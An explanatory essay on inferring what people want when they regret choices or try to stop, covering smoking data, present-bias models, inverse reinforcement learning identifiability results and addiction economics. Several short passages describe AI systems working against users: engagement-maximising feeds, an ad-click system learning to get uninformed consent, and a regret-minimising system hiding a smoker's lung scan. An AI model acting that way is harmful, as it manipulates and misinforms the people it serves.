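# Inferring what people want when they regret their choices or try to stop

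## The problem: choices that people regret or try to reverse

Preference inference means working out what a person wants from what they do and say. Economists do this when they estimate demand from purchases, and engineers do it when they build a feed that ranks videos by what each viewer watched before. Both usually assume that people choose what they want. That assumption becomes doubtful when someone chooses something, regrets it, and then chooses it again.

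A smoker buys a pack of cigarettes every day, but she says she wishes she had never started, and she has tried to quit several times. Someone who saw only her receipts would conclude that she likes cigarettes very much, but what she says suggests that she wants to be rid of them. Anyone who builds a system to serve her has to decide how much weight to give her purchases and her statements.

Most smokers are in something like her position. *Adult Smoking Cessation*, an analysis of federal survey data by VanFrank, Malarcher and colleagues for the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), reports that 28.8 million American adults smoked in 2022. Of these, 67.7% wanted to quit and 53.3% tried within the year, but only 8.8% succeeded in going at least six months without cigarettes. For 2024, the American Cancer Society's *Cancer Prevention & Early Detection Facts & Figures 2026* reports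 that 55% tried and about 11% succeeded. The Society adjusts its figures for age, so they aren't directly comparable with those for 2022.

The 8.8% is a share of all smokers. Dividing it by the share who tried to quit in 2022 shows that roughly one in six of those who tried reached six months, but a person who quit four months before the interview counts as having tried and cannot yet count as having succeeded. British researchers use a looser test. They count anyone still not smoking at the time of the survey as a success, according to *Over a million quit smoking in 2025*, a release from the charity Action on Smoking and Health. In Great Britain in 2025, 35% of past-year smokers tried to stop and 29% of those succeeded, the trade magazine Convenience Store reported from University College London's figures.

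Whether someone manages to stop is poor evidence of how much they wanted to. In the CDC data, adults without a high school diploma were about as likely to want to quit smoking as adults with a graduate degree (64.3% against 67.8%). But fewer of them tried (47.7% against 64.9%), and far fewer succeeded (4.0% against 16.8%). Someone who looked only at who still smoked would conclude that the less educated group liked cigarettes much more. That may be partly true, since a yes-or-no question about wanting to quit does not measure how badly anyone wants it. But VanFrank and colleagues also point to unequal barriers, such as whether insurance covers treatment. Only 38.3% of the people who tried to quit used counselling or medication.

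Even more smokers regret having started than want to quit. *The near-universal experience of regret among smokers in four countries* (2004) draws on telephone interviews with over 8,000 adult smokers in Canada, the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia, held in late 2002 as part of the International Tobacco Control survey. About 90% agreed that if they had to do it over again, they would not have started. *Regretting Ever Starting to Smoke* (Nayak, Pechacek and colleagues, 2017) reports a lower figure from 1,331 American smokers in a 2014 web panel. When asked whether they would start again, 71.5% answered "no", about 21% "don't know" and about 8% "yes".

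The paper attributes the difference to the answer scale and the switch from telephone to web. Few smokers in either survey actively stood by their decision, and the difference seems to be that people who were unsure had an answer option that fit them. The lower figure is probably safer for a designer who wants to use regret as evidence. Even that figure may partly reflect other people's disapproval, since smokers in the four-country survey who thought smoking socially unacceptable were more likely to express regret.

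### Terms

A person's revealed preference is what an observer infers they want from what they choose. The smoker buys cigarettes every day, so the observer infers that she wants to smoke. Her stated preference is what she says she wants when asked. Her reflective preference is what she would endorse after informed, unhurried thought. Her stated preference may differ from her reflective one, since she might tell a doctor that she wants to quit because that is what people usually tell doctors.

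Regret is a person's later judgement or feeling that they should have chosen otherwise. (In machine learning, "regret" instead means the gap between the reward an algorithm collected and the reward the best alternative strategy would have collected.) An attempt to stop is anything a person does to end or reduce a behaviour, whether or not it works. Examples include quitting cigarettes, deleting an app, setting a time limit, cancelling a subscription and saying goodbye to a chatbot.

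People can regret something without trying to stop. In the sample of smokers that Nayak and colleagues analysed, 71.5% regretted starting and 61.8% had not tried to quit in the past year, so at least 33% must have regretted starting but made no recent attempt to quit. It would be wrong to infer that these people were content with smoking because they hadn't tried to quit.

*Debiasing or regularisation* describes a firm consensus among economists before behavioural economics took off late in the twentieth century. They held that people's preferences are consistent and do not shift with irrelevant context, and that people's choices reveal them, so welfare can be measured by how well those preferences are satisfied. Beshears, Choi and colleagues, in *How Are Preferences Revealed*, observe that economists nearly always equate revealed preferences with a person's true interests. They think this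 is sometimes reasonable, but name five conditions that make a mismatch more likely: passive choice, complexity, limited personal experience, third-party marketing, and choices whose benefits and drawbacks come at different times.

Smoking meets several of these conditions. Most of the smokers in the 2014 survey had started without much thought, and more than half had not considered how long they would keep smoking. Manufacturers market cigarettes heavily. Smoking gives pleasure immediately but causes disease decades later.

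### Present bias

Economists have a standard model for choices with early pleasures and late costs. Present bias means giving extra weight to what is immediate, so that a person drops an earlier plan when the moment comes. The economists O'Donoghue and Rabin, in *Doing It Now or Later* (1999), write it with two numbers, beta and delta. In their model, a person on any given day values a course of action at

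u₀ + β(δu₁ + δ²u₂ + …)

where u₀ is the pleasure or pain of today, u₁ that of tomorrow, and so on. Delta (δ) is ordinary impatience, which discounts each further day by the same proportion. Beta (β) shrinks everything that is not today. When β equals 1 there is no present bias, and the smaller it gets the more today counts.

Suppose that smoking a cigarette on Tuesday would give the smoker 10 units of pleasure that day and cause her 15 units of harm on Wednesday. (The real harm is spread over years, but putting it all on one day simplifies the arithmetic.) Let β be ½ and δ be 1.

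- On Monday both the pleasure and the harm lie in the future, so she halves both: ½ × 10 − ½ × 15 = −2.5. She plans not to smoke.
- On Tuesday the pleasure is immediate and only the harm is halved: 10 − ½ × 15 = +2.5. She smokes.

By Wednesday the pleasure is over, she suffers the full harm of 15, and she wishes she had kept to the plan. She learned nothing new between Monday and Tuesday, and her liking for cigarettes did not change. Ordinary impatience, where β is 1, could not have caused the reversal either, because Monday's sum would then be Tuesday's sum multiplied by δ. The two sums would have the same sign, so she would make the same decision on both days.

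A shopkeeper who sees only Tuesday's purchase will infer that the cigarette is worth it to her. He would infer the same about a smoker who had no present bias and expected just 7.5 units of harm, and nobody who saw only that purchase could tell which of the two women had made it.

Which of her valuations should count is a separate and disputed question. O'Donoghue and Rabin favour the "long-run perspective", which is what a person would wish now, if fully informed, about their future behaviour. That is close to reflective preference, and by that measure the cigarette leaves her 5 units worse off. They admit that such comparisons are "in principle problematic", because the person disagrees with herself from one day to the next.

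It also matters whether she foresees the reversal. A naive smoker, who doesn't, sincerely believes on Monday that she will abstain on Tuesday, and when she fails, she believes she will abstain on Wednesday. Naive people tend to put off tasks like quitting, which are unpleasant now and whose benefits come later. O'Donoghue and Rabin show that even a very slight present bias can harm them greatly if they keep putting the task off.

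A sophisticated person foresees the reversal and may look for a commitment device, an arrangement that restricts or penalises her own later choices. A smoker might give her cigarettes to her sister, or promise a colleague £50 if she smokes before Friday. A naive smoker sees no reason to do this. So when a smoker uses a commitment device, that is good evidence of a conflict, but a smoker who doesn't use one may be either content or just overconfident.

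But foresight does not always help. A sophisticated smoker who is sure she will give in by the weekend may see no point in holding out until Thursday, and so may give in earlier than a naive smoker who still expects to resist. O'Donoghue and Rabin suspect that most people are partly sophisticated and partly naive. People sign up for clinics, but they also keep predicting that tomorrow they will have the willpower they lacked today.

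Temptation is the pull an option has on a person's choice beyond the value the person sees in it on reflection. It can come from present bias, from habit, or from an open packet on the table. The two-number model leaves out the last two.

### How software turns behaviour into wants

The smoker's problem takes a different form in each of three common techniques. A recommender system picks the next video or post for a user. Engineers train it on records of engagement (measured use such as clicks, watch time, session length or messages sent) to predict which items will get more engagement from each person. Inverse reinforcement learning searches for the goals, or "reward function", that would explain a record of behaviour. Given the smoker's week, the simplest version would assign a high reward to cigarettes. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model, often a chatbot,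 towards responses that people rate highly. People compare or score its answers, and engineers train a second model to predict those ratings. They then adjust the chatbot to produce answers that the second model scores well. The raters usually judge an answer soon after reading it, before anyone has acted on the advice.

Inferring what people want from what they do requires an assumption about how the two are related. Suppose the assumption is that people choose what is best for them, apart from some random error. If someone resolves on Monday to quit smoking but smokes a cigarette on Tuesday, the cigarette is treated as something they wanted, and the resolution is ignored because it never became a purchase, a click or a rating.

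*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) uses a bowl of potato chips to illustrate the mistake of assuming that people want more of whatever they consume. A party guest eats nearly all the chips, and the host refills the bowl to please them. The guest may have loved the chips, or may have been hoping that the host would take them away. The paper likewise models an online user as having an impulsive side and a thoughtful side. Whenever an item appeals to the impulsive side, the user goes on to the next one without considering whether to leave. If people had only the thoughtful side, longer sessions would mean happier users. With both, a user can stay a long time and get little out of it, so a change that raises engagement may leave people better or worse off.

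If guests are emptying a bowl of salad rather than chips, the host can safely refill it. Kleinberg and colleagues do not think that all online content is addictive, or that everything that appeals to impulse does harm. A designer who treated every long session as a relapse would make the opposite mistake and take away things that people are glad to have. Designers need a way to tell the cases apart, and engagement figures alone do not provide one. The authors remark that a person who publicly announces that they are deleting their account is often one of the heaviest users. Judged by engagement alone, that person would seem to be one of the most satisfied users until they left.

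Their imagined platform is run only to make its users happy, and it still goes wrong. Real firms often have a further reason to take choices at face value. A firm that sells advertising in a feed earns more from each extra minute of use. If it also treats each extra minute as proof of satisfaction, maximising revenue and serving users look like the same job. Once it counts failed attempts to leave as evidence of what users want, the two can conflict, and the firm may have to give up income to act on what it has learned.

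Nobody at the firm needs to intend any harm. *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (Benthall and Shekman, 2023) points out that a system whose only objective is total ad clicks can learn to show users an interface that gets their consent without informing them. Changing how the firm earns money would remove the conflict of interest, but the host would still misread the empty bowl.

### The steps of the task

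Benthall and Shekman write about systems whose operators owe their users a legal duty of loyalty and care. They propose that designers determine the context, whom the system serves and what is in those people's best interests before assessing whether the system is loyal and careful. Inferring what someone wants from choices they regret should follow a similar order.

1. Decide what to infer. For the smoker this might be her reflective preference about smoking at all, or only whether she wants help today. Observation cannot settle which one matters, so the designer has to choose and give reasons.
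2. Gather evidence. Purchases are cheap to record. Regret and attempts to stop take more effort, because somebody has to ask people at a suitable time, or notice when they try to leave.
3. Estimate. The designer needs an explicit account of how choices, statements and attempts each depend on what the person wants, including how each can mislead. A failed attempt might reflect a weak wish, or a strong wish and no access to treatment.
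4. Act. An estimate might lead a service to rank a feed differently, offer a time limit, or simply let somebody go when they say goodbye. Confidence that is enough for offering a limit may be far too little for imposing one.
5. Check. The designer goes back to the same people later and asks whether they endorse what the system did, while watching for the possibility that the system has itself changed what they say.

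## Why choices alone cannot show what a person wants

To infer what the smoker wants from what she does, an observer needs an account of how the two are connected. Mindermann and Armstrong, in *Occam’s razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018), describe the connection in a very general way. They treat a person as two parts. One is a reward function, R, which gives every action in every situation a score between −1 and 1. The higher the score, the more she wants to take that action. The other is a planner, p, the procedure that turns those scores into actions. The planner includes her reasoning, but also her habits, her present bias and her lapses of memory. Together the two parts produce a policy, π, which is a full list of what she would do in every situation she might meet:

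p(R) = π

An observer sees only the policy, and usually only a little of it. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer the reward from what the observer sees. Mindermann and Armstrong consider the easiest case, in which the observer already knows the whole policy and could predict every cigarette the smoker will ever buy. The observer still cannot tell what she wants, because many different pairs of planner and reward lead to the same policy, including the three below.

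- She is rational and wants to smoke. Her planner picks the action with the highest score, and smoking has the highest score.
- She is biased and wants to quit. By her own scores she would be better off without cigarettes, but her planner is present-biased, so she smokes.
- She is perfectly anti-rational and hates every cigarette. Her planner always picks the action with the lowest score, and smoking has the lowest score.

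Three women buy the same pack of cigarettes at the same shop every morning, but they would need different help. The first might like a reminder when she runs low, and the second might like help with quitting. The third hates everything she does, so she would want someone to stop her from smoking, eating breakfast and looking both ways before she crosses the road. Nearly everyone would reject this third explanation of the purchases as silly, but they would be relying on what they already believe about people, because the purchases themselves don't rule it out.

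Asking the smoker what she wants does not settle the question, because her answers are also behavior and so are part of her full policy. Suppose she says she wishes she had never started. The biased smoker might say this because it is true. The rational smoker might say it because she wants her doctor's approval as well as her cigarettes, and the anti-rational smoker might say it because she hates saying it.

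For any policy and any reward function, some planner connects the two, because a planner can ignore the reward function and produce the policy regardless. An observer who knows all of a person's behaviour therefore cannot use it to rule out any reward function. Mathematicians call results of this kind "no free lunch" theorems, because they show that a method cannot succeed without prior assumptions. Whatever a machine does on the smoker's behalf, there is some reward function under which it falls short of the best result by at least half of the worst shortfall that any behaviour could cause. Mindermann and Armstrong compare the theorem to David Hume's argument that nobody can get from what is to what ought to be without a further premise.

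*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys a milder version of the problem, which economists have long known. Even if an observer assumes that people maximise their rewards, their choices reveal only how much better one action is than another in the same situation, and many reward functions fit those differences. If an experiment lets the observer watch the same person in two environments where actions have sufficiently different consequences, he can work out her rewards up to a constant. But he must still assume that she maximises them. Without that assumption, the anti-rational explanation would fit her choices however many environments he watched her in.

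### Why the simplest explanation does not help

When several theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest, but that rule does not settle what the smoker wants. Mindermann and Armstrong measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of it, and they show that some of the simplest pairs of wants and decision rules are useless. In one, she wants nothing (every action scores 0) and just follows her policy. In another, whatever she does scores 1, everything else scores 0, and she always takes the highest score. On that account she wants exactly what she does, so she never makes a mistake. A third pair reverses the signs, so that whatever she does scores -1, everything else scores 0, and she always takes the lowest score.

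Running any pair that fits her behaviour produces her policy, so no such pair can be much shorter than the shortest program for that policy. Each of the useless pairs consists of that program and a few extra lines, so no pair that fits can be much simpler than the useless ones.

The same trick works on sensible explanations. If we start with the explanation that the smoker is biased and wants to quit, we can reverse the sign of all her rewards and add a step to her planner that reverses them back. The new explanation predicts exactly the same behavior, but in it she wants the opposite of everything she wanted in the first. The change adds about two minus signs. Which version is shorter can depend on whether the programming language has a built-in command for finding the largest number or the smallest, which has nothing to do with the smoker.

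Mindermann and Armstrong also argue that any sensible pair is probably much more complex than the useless ones, because it would have to quantify every human bias. One such bias is anchoring, the tendency to pay more for something after hearing a large but irrelevant number. A full account would have to include why this effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as rational, and some change their minds when they hear an argument for the other side.

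This part of the case is weaker and is offered only as a conjecture. A sensible pair of planner and reward could contain a great deal of information and still be the shortest way to produce the behaviour. If something like a planner and a reward existed as separate parts of the brain, the shortest program for the smoker might well include them. Physicists, similarly, could always "explain" events with a law that lists them, yet they still trust simplicity. But nobody has shown that the shortest program for a person would divide into a planner and a reward, and even if it did, the problem of the minus signs would remain.

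### Why more data does not help

The AI researcher Paul Christiano reaches a similar conclusion by imagining a computer with unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any possible sequence of observations. The computer's task is to find any reasonable approximation to what that person wants. Christiano calls this the "easy goal inference problem" because real systems have much less data and computing power, and he thinks it is still far from solved.

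A machine with such a table could imitate the smoker perfectly, so it would buy the cigarettes too. To help her do better than she does alone, it would also need a model of her mistakes, to separate the actions it should copy from those it should not. Making predictions more accurate, the usual way to improve a model, would only make the imitation closer. The model of her mistakes has to come from somewhere else, and Christiano regards it as the main part of the work. The standard model of mistakes simply assumes that people tend to choose better options, with some random slips. He accepts that this is good enough for narrow tasks such as driving from one place to another. It does badly with the smoker, because she goes to the same shop every morning and random slips would not be so regular.

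Better models of planning improve predictions. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, used records of 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 people driving on a simulated highway. The standard method assumes that people plan over the whole task. Their model instead assumes that people look a limited distance ahead, and that this distance varies with the situation. It correctly predicted 64.7% of actions in the road-crossing task, against 54.9% for the standard method, and 71.8% on the highway, against 62.9%. This is decent evidence that people look less far ahead than the standard method assumes. But a model with the opposite reward, and a planner that seeks low reward where the original seeks high, would make the same predictions. Kim and colleagues state that inferring a reward requires an assumption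 about how the person plans.

We could also assume that people eventually learn what is good for them. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) give the example of someone who tries several genres of film before finding that she likes thrillers most. They prove that what an observer can infer about her preferences depends on how he assumes she learns. If he assumes only that her choices get closer to the best on average, he can identify the best option for her, but he isn't guaranteed to learn how much better it is than the others. If he assumes that her estimates of each option approach the truth, and that she picks options in proportion to a fixed function of those estimates, he can also infer how much better it is, with growing accuracy.

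Either assumption would be risky with someone who has smoked for twenty years. The observer would conclude that she had finished learning and found that cigarettes suited her, and would grow more certain the longer she failed to quit.

### When the observer already knows the bias

Suppose the observer's assumption about the planner is correct, so he knows exactly how the person discounts the future. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) shows that he may still be unable to infer what he needs to know about the person's preferences.

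Their example uses hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward t steps away has a weight of 1/(1 + t). An immediate reward counts in full, one a step away counts for half, and one two steps away counts for a third. People who discount this way may abandon their plans, as in the model with beta and delta. A woman is deciding whether to join a gym. Buying the membership is worth −1 to her, exercising −16, enjoying the benefits 30, and going home 0.

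- Before she buys, joining and exercising is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1. That beats going home, so she plans to join and exercise.
- After she has bought the membership, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1. Going home is worth 0, so she now prefers to go home.

What she does next depends on how she handles the conflict. If she is resolute, she sticks to her first plan and exercises. If she is naive, she buys the membership and then goes home. If she is sophisticated, she foresees that she would not exercise, so she doesn't buy the membership. The same values and discounting lead to three different behaviours, so an observer who saw her walk past the gym could easily conclude that exercise was not worth the trouble to her.

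An observer might do better if he also knew that the person was naive. But Skalse and Abate prove that in nearly every environment, every reward function has an alternative that produces the same behaviour under the person's own way of discounting, but different behaviour under one that gives the next step a different weight relative to the present. This is a problem for an observer who wants to help her, because he wants to know what she would choose without her bias.

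A second naive woman with different values makes this concrete. She discounts in exactly the same way as the first.

| | First woman | Second woman |
|---|---|---|
| Buying the membership | −1 | 1 |
| Exercising | −16 | −1 |
| Enjoying the benefits | 30 | 0 |
| Going home | 0 | 0 |
| Advantage of buying, as she sees it beforehand | 1 | 1 |
| Advantage of exercising, as she sees it after buying | −1 | −1 |
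| Total without discounting: buy and exercise | 13 | 0 |
| Total without discounting: buy and go home | −1 | 1 |

Both women buy a membership and go home. They would also make random slips equally often, since the advantages that drive their choices are the same. But the first meant to exercise and loses 14 units by not doing so, while the second just likes being a member and never meant to exercise. If the gym pushed both to come more often, it would help the first and annoy the second. The gym could never tell from its attendance records which woman was which, but it might learn more by asking them beforehand what they planned to do, or afterwards whether they regretted staying away.

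An observer also cannot infer the strength of the bias from choices alone. In *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov (2025) study people who foresee their own present bias. They prove that for any values of beta and delta, some set of utilities fits the observed choices perfectly. An economist can narrow down the values by assuming, for example, that some circumstance changes the later consequences of a choice but not its immediate appeal. Even then, the data usually give a good estimate of beta multiplied by delta but a poor estimate of each separately. Abbring and colleagues suggest that looking at whether people are willing to restrict their own future choices may be more promising.

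### Treating regret as true

People infer what others want all the time, and they often agree. If behaviour and simplicity are not enough for these inferences, people must also be relying on something else. Mindermann and Armstrong call this a normative assumption, meaning an assumption about what counts as a person's real goal. Observing behaviour cannot confirm or refute it. Armstrong has proposed regret as a source of such assumptions. The observer would treat a person's expressed regret as true information about that person's rewards.

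He illustrates this with a man who has an even chance of receiving a sword or an iPhone. If the man gets the sword, he says that he is happy with his gift, and if he gets the iPhone, he says that he is unhappy. Armstrong considers only two planners, one fully rational and one fully anti-rational. In a slightly condensed form of his notation, three numbers describe what the man wants:

- g is how much more he values the sword than the iPhone.
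- s is how much more he wants to say "happy" than "unhappy" when he has the sword.
- i is how much more he wants to say "happy" than "unhappy" when he has the iPhone.

A rational man who talks this way must have a positive s and a negative i, and an anti-rational man must have the opposite signs. Neither condition involves g, because the man had no say in which gift he got. His words therefore give no evidence of whether he wanted the sword, and four kinds of person remain possible.

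| Planner | Prefers | Wants to | If his words are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | Sword | Tell the truth, and does | Possible |
| Rational | iPhone | Lie, and does | Excluded |
| Anti-rational | Sword | Lie, but tells the truth | Possible |
| Anti-rational | iPhone | Tell the truth, but lies | Excluded |

If we assume his expressed regret is true, g must be positive, which rules out both of the men who prefer the iPhone and settles which gift he wanted. But the assumption doesn't rule out the anti-rational liar, who wants the sword and wants to hide that preference. Because he always does the opposite of what he wants, he reveals it, so his words are true and he satisfies the assumption.

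Armstrong then lets the man do something that changes his chances of getting the sword. If the man later says he wanted it, he looks rational if he tried to get it and anti-rational if he tried to avoid it. But there are now two decisions to explain, so he could be rational about getting gifts and anti-rational about discussing them. A mixed planner like this is more complicated than one that is rational throughout. Preferring simpler explanations, which didn't help earlier, can now give a reason to doubt the mixed planner, especially if the man's words and efforts keep agreeing over many trials.

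The smoker is harder to interpret because she buys cigarettes and says she wishes she hadn't. With only Armstrong's two planners to choose from, an observer who believed her regret would have to call her anti-rational about cigarettes. He needs a planner with present bias instead. He could then use her regret to decide which way to read the conflict between her words and her actions, but he would still have to explain how that conflict arises.

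In a later post, *Normative assumptions*, Armstrong distinguishes regret about an outcome from regret about one's own action. A smoker who is sorry that cigarettes cause cancer may still think she made the right choice. If she says that she knew she was making a mistake as she lit up, she is describing a fault in her own planning, and that kind of regret is more useful for telling the planner from the reward.

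Armstrong has serious doubts about the proposal because the accuracy of expressed regret depends on the context. A man may tell his friends that he dislikes a present, but he will probably say something else to the beloved and rather formal relative who gave it to him. The observer then needs rules for when to believe regret, and complicated rules make it hard again to tell biases from values. The observer could ask people which of their regrets are genuine, but their answers may be inaccurate for the same reasons. Having other people label the lies would only replace one person's biases with another's.

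Armstrong also warns that a system that relied on regret alone would end up just minimising regret. It might steer the smoker away from any choice she could later feel bad about, such as applying for a difficult job, and keep her from seeing her lung scan. She would have fewer regrets, but nobody would think she had got what she wanted. Armstrong concludes that regret has to be balanced against other normative assumptions, though he does not say how much weight each should get.

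### Why attempts to stop need an assumption too

An attempt to stop is itself behaviour, so it is consistent with every kind of planner. This is true even though it may seem like stronger evidence than an expression of regret, since it usually takes effort or sacrifice and people sometimes make one when nobody is watching. When the smoker throws away her cigarettes on Sunday night and buys more on Tuesday, the order of events does not show which act was the mistake. She might want to quit and have given in to temptation on Tuesday, or she might want to smoke and have lapsed on Sunday, perhaps after seeing a frightening advertisement. Similarly, someone who deletes a dating app after a bad evening and reinstalls it at breakfast may well have acted on impulse when deleting it.

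Even choosing a commitment device doesn't reliably show what a person wants, although in theory only someone who foresees a conflict with herself would want one. Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2021) tested this idea in *Who Chooses Commitment?* by offering people contracts to go to the gym more often and contracts to go less often. About half of the people who took a contract for more visits also took one for fewer, and a simple wish to exercise more cannot explain both choices. People who took the contracts were hardly more likely than others to show signs of present bias, or of being aware of it. When the researchers made people more aware of the problem, demand for the contracts fell, although it should have risen if awareness drives demand. The study covers only gym visits, and a smoker who gives her cigarettes to her sister may have clearer reasons. Still, the results are good grounds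 for not treating a signed contract as a direct measure of what someone wants.

To count attempts to stop as evidence of a goal, then, a designer has to assume something about them, for example that someone who goes to effort or expense to end a habit, in private and while calm, usually wants to end it. This assumption can serve the same purpose as the one about the sword. If a smoker regrets her habit, buys patches, avoids the shop and tries to quit again every January, a single wish to quit explains all of it, while an observer who thinks she is happy to smoke needs a separate explanation for each act. Such an explanation could easily be right for one attempt, but it is much harder to believe for ten made in different circumstances.

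A reader who commented on *Normative assumptions* pointed out that any apparently irrational pattern of choices could be rational for someone who simply enjoyed making those choices. A smoker, for example, could enjoy the cycle of quitting and relapsing for its own sake. People dismiss this explanation because it is not the sort of thing people care about. That judgement comes from what they know of human psychology, which the smoker's record of quitting and relapsing cannot supply.

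## Deciding whose judgement counts

The smoker plans on Monday to abstain, smokes on Tuesday and regrets it on Wednesday. What she would prefer on reflection may differ from all three of these judgements. A designer who wants to serve her has to give one of the four priority. He can't tell which from her behaviour, so he needs an argument, and economists and philosophers have offered arguments for each.

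### The person choosing

In *A Theory of Rational Addiction*, Becker and Murphy (1988) argue that even strong addictions are usually rational, in the sense that the addict follows a consistent plan to make her whole life go as well as possible by her own standards. On this view, a cigarette that most people would call a lapse is usually part of the smoker's plan.

In their model, past smoking leaves behind a stock, S, which grows with every cigarette and fades at a constant rate:

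change in S = c − dS

Here c is how much she smokes now, and d is how quickly the effects of past smoking wear off. A larger stock makes her worse off but makes the next cigarette more appealing, and she foresees both effects. The full price of a cigarette is its shop price plus the value of the future harm. She is addicted if smoking more today leads her to smoke more later, which happens when the appeal of cigarettes grows faster than their full price. This is more likely if she cares little about the future or if the effects of past smoking wear off quickly.

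The model accounts for some behaviour that looks irrational. In a strong addiction, smoking sustains itself above a certain stock of past smoking and falls to nothing just below it, so a heavily addicted person who decides to quit will stop abruptly and accept a large loss now for a larger gain later. Before that she may try a clinic, then chewing gum, then jogging, looking for a less painful method. Becker and Murphy compare smokers who say they want to quit but can't with single people who say they want to marry but can't. Both will act once they find a way to make the benefits of changing outweigh the losses. Addicts can also be unhappy under this theory. Some became addicted because of a divorce or a death, and would be even unhappier if someone took the drug away.

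If Becker and Murphy are right, a failed attempt to stop shows that quitting is hard, not that smoking was a mistake. Addicts cut down before price rises that they expect, which is some evidence for Becker and Murphy's view. Bernheim and Rangel (2005) accept this finding in *From neuroscience to public policy*, although they have a rival theory. But it only shows that addicts think ahead some of the time. Becker and Murphy's standard of rationality is also low, since it allows a person to ignore the future entirely.

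Regret and commitment are harder for the theory to explain. A smoker who had foreseen everything would not later say she should never have started. Orphanides and Zervos, in *Rational Addiction with Learning and Regret* (1995), answer that people don't know beforehand how easily they will become addicted, so some of them take a reasonable gamble and lose. That could explain much of the regret about starting. It doesn't explain why a smoker gives her cigarettes to her sister, because someone following a consistent plan gains nothing from having fewer options.

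Gul and Pesendorfer (2001), in *Temptation and Self-Control*, find a place for commitment without giving up consistency. Their example is a woman who prefers a vegetarian lunch when she thinks about it in the morning, but who will crave a hamburger at noon. She may pick a vegetarian restaurant so that she doesn't have to face the hamburger. In their model she values a menu A, meaning the set of options she will face later, at

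U(A) = max [u(x) + v(x)] − max v(y)

where x and y each range over everything on the menu. The number u is what an option is worth to her when nothing else tempts her, and v is how strongly it tempts her. She picks the option with the highest u + v. If that is not the most tempting one, she pays a cost of self-control equal to the difference in v.

Suppose that smoking tonight is worth −5 to the smoker, not smoking is worth 0, and not smoking has no pull at all.

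- With no cigarettes in the house, the evening is worth 0.
- If there are cigarettes and their pull is 3, smoking scores −5 + 3 = −2 and not smoking scores 0. She abstains, but resisting costs her 3, so the evening is worth −3.
- If their pull is 8, smoking scores −5 + 8 = 3, so she smokes. She spends nothing on resisting, and the evening is worth −5.

Someone who dislikes being tempted by cigarettes is better off without them in the house, even on an evening when she would have resisted them. Her preferences don't change during the day, so a designer can respect her choices and still hide the cigarettes when she asks.

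When temptation always wins, Gul and Pesendorfer's model predicts the same behaviour as an older one by the economist Robert Strotz, in which a person's preferences change from one period to the next. But removing a tempting option clearly makes her better off in Gul and Pesendorfer's model, while in Strotz's it is never a clear improvement, because a change counts as one only if it makes every version of her better off. Gul and Pesendorfer (2002), in *Self Control, Revealed Preference and Consumption Choice*, draw a similar contrast with the beta-delta model. Whether the smoker benefits therefore depends partly on whether we describe her as one person or several. Gul and Pesendorfer's model also assumes that she feels no temptation while she chooses the menu. Her choice in the morning therefore determines what counts as good for her, and someone who sided with the evening smoker could fairly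 question that assumption.

Gul and Pesendorfer have also argued that economists should test their models on choices alone, which would exclude expressions of regret. In *How mindless is standard economics really?*, Schipper (2009) replies that standard theory has content that no choice procedure can reveal, and that economists make meaningful use of other evidence. If so, a designer who treats regret as evidence departs less from ordinary economic practice than it may seem.

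### The person planning beforehand

On Monday the smoker is calm, and present bias does not distort her plan. She is also thinking about cigarettes in general, while on Tuesday she is thinking about a particular cigarette.

But she may be calm only because she is far from the experience. Christensen-Szalanski, in *Discount Functions and the Measurement of Patients' Values* (1984), asked women about pain relief at several points before, during and after childbirth. A month before the birth and in early labour, they tended to prefer avoiding anaesthesia. In active labour they wanted it, and a month after the birth they again preferred to avoid it. The plan and the later judgement both conflict with the choice made in active labour. Yet few people would want a hospital to refuse pain relief to a woman who asks for it then. She knows how much labour hurts, which she had not learned a month earlier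 and may not remember well a month later.

The reply is that labour and smoking differ in their lasting effects. In labour, the pain is a large part of what is at stake, and the woman choosing is the one who feels it. The harm from smoking lasts long after the craving passes. A smoker who has tried to quit before also knows what the craving is like, so her fifth plan to quit should count for more than her first, although an observer who counted only successes would trust it less.

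### Setting some choices aside

Another approach infers what people want from their choices but ignores some of those choices. Bernheim and Rangel (2004), in *Addiction and Cue-Triggered Decision Processes*, propose that addicts' drug use is often a mistake, that experience makes addicts sensitive to cues that trigger the mistake, and that they know this and try to manage it.

They base this on neuroscience. The brain has a quick system for learning which actions bring short-term rewards in which surroundings. Addictive drugs act on this system directly, so a familiar bar or the smell of smoke can make it forecast far more reward than the drug will give. Slower reasoning sometimes overrides the forecast. In the model, a person chooses what she most prefers when she is in a "cold" mode, but in a "hot" mode she always uses the drug, whatever she prefers. How often she enters the hot mode depends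 on her past use, on chance, and on whether she stays at home or goes to a party.

This explains some facts that a consistent plan does not. People often relapse long after withdrawal, when most of the hardship of quitting is behind them. Some check into locked clinics because they expect a craving and don't want to be free to act on it. Some call their drug use a mistake even while they are using.

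Other evidence fits both theories. Soldiers who became addicted to heroin in Vietnam relapsed much less after returning home than other young male addicts did. Bernheim and Rangel suggest that the veterans met fewer of the old cues. Becker and Murphy also discuss these veterans, and in their model the end of a stressful period can lower the demand for a drug.

Even under the cue theory, people smoke many cigarettes by choice. In a simulation of a drug resembling cigarettes, Bernheim and Rangel set the chance of unwanted use at no more than 25% a week, compared with 80% for one resembling heroin. The simulated smoker smokes regularly and on purpose for years, and tries to abstain only when the damage to her health begins to show. These numbers are illustrative, but a designer still can't assume that everything an addicted person does is a malfunction. Bernheim and Rangel also note that there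 is debate over whether television and internet use can be clinically addictive.

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, give a more general rule. One option is better for a person than another if she never chooses the second when the first is available. If her choice reverses with things like the time, the default option or an irrelevant number she has just heard, the rule doesn't rank the two options. The smoker's Monday and Tuesday choices therefore cancel out, and the designer learns only that she prefers a cheap packet to an identical expensive one.

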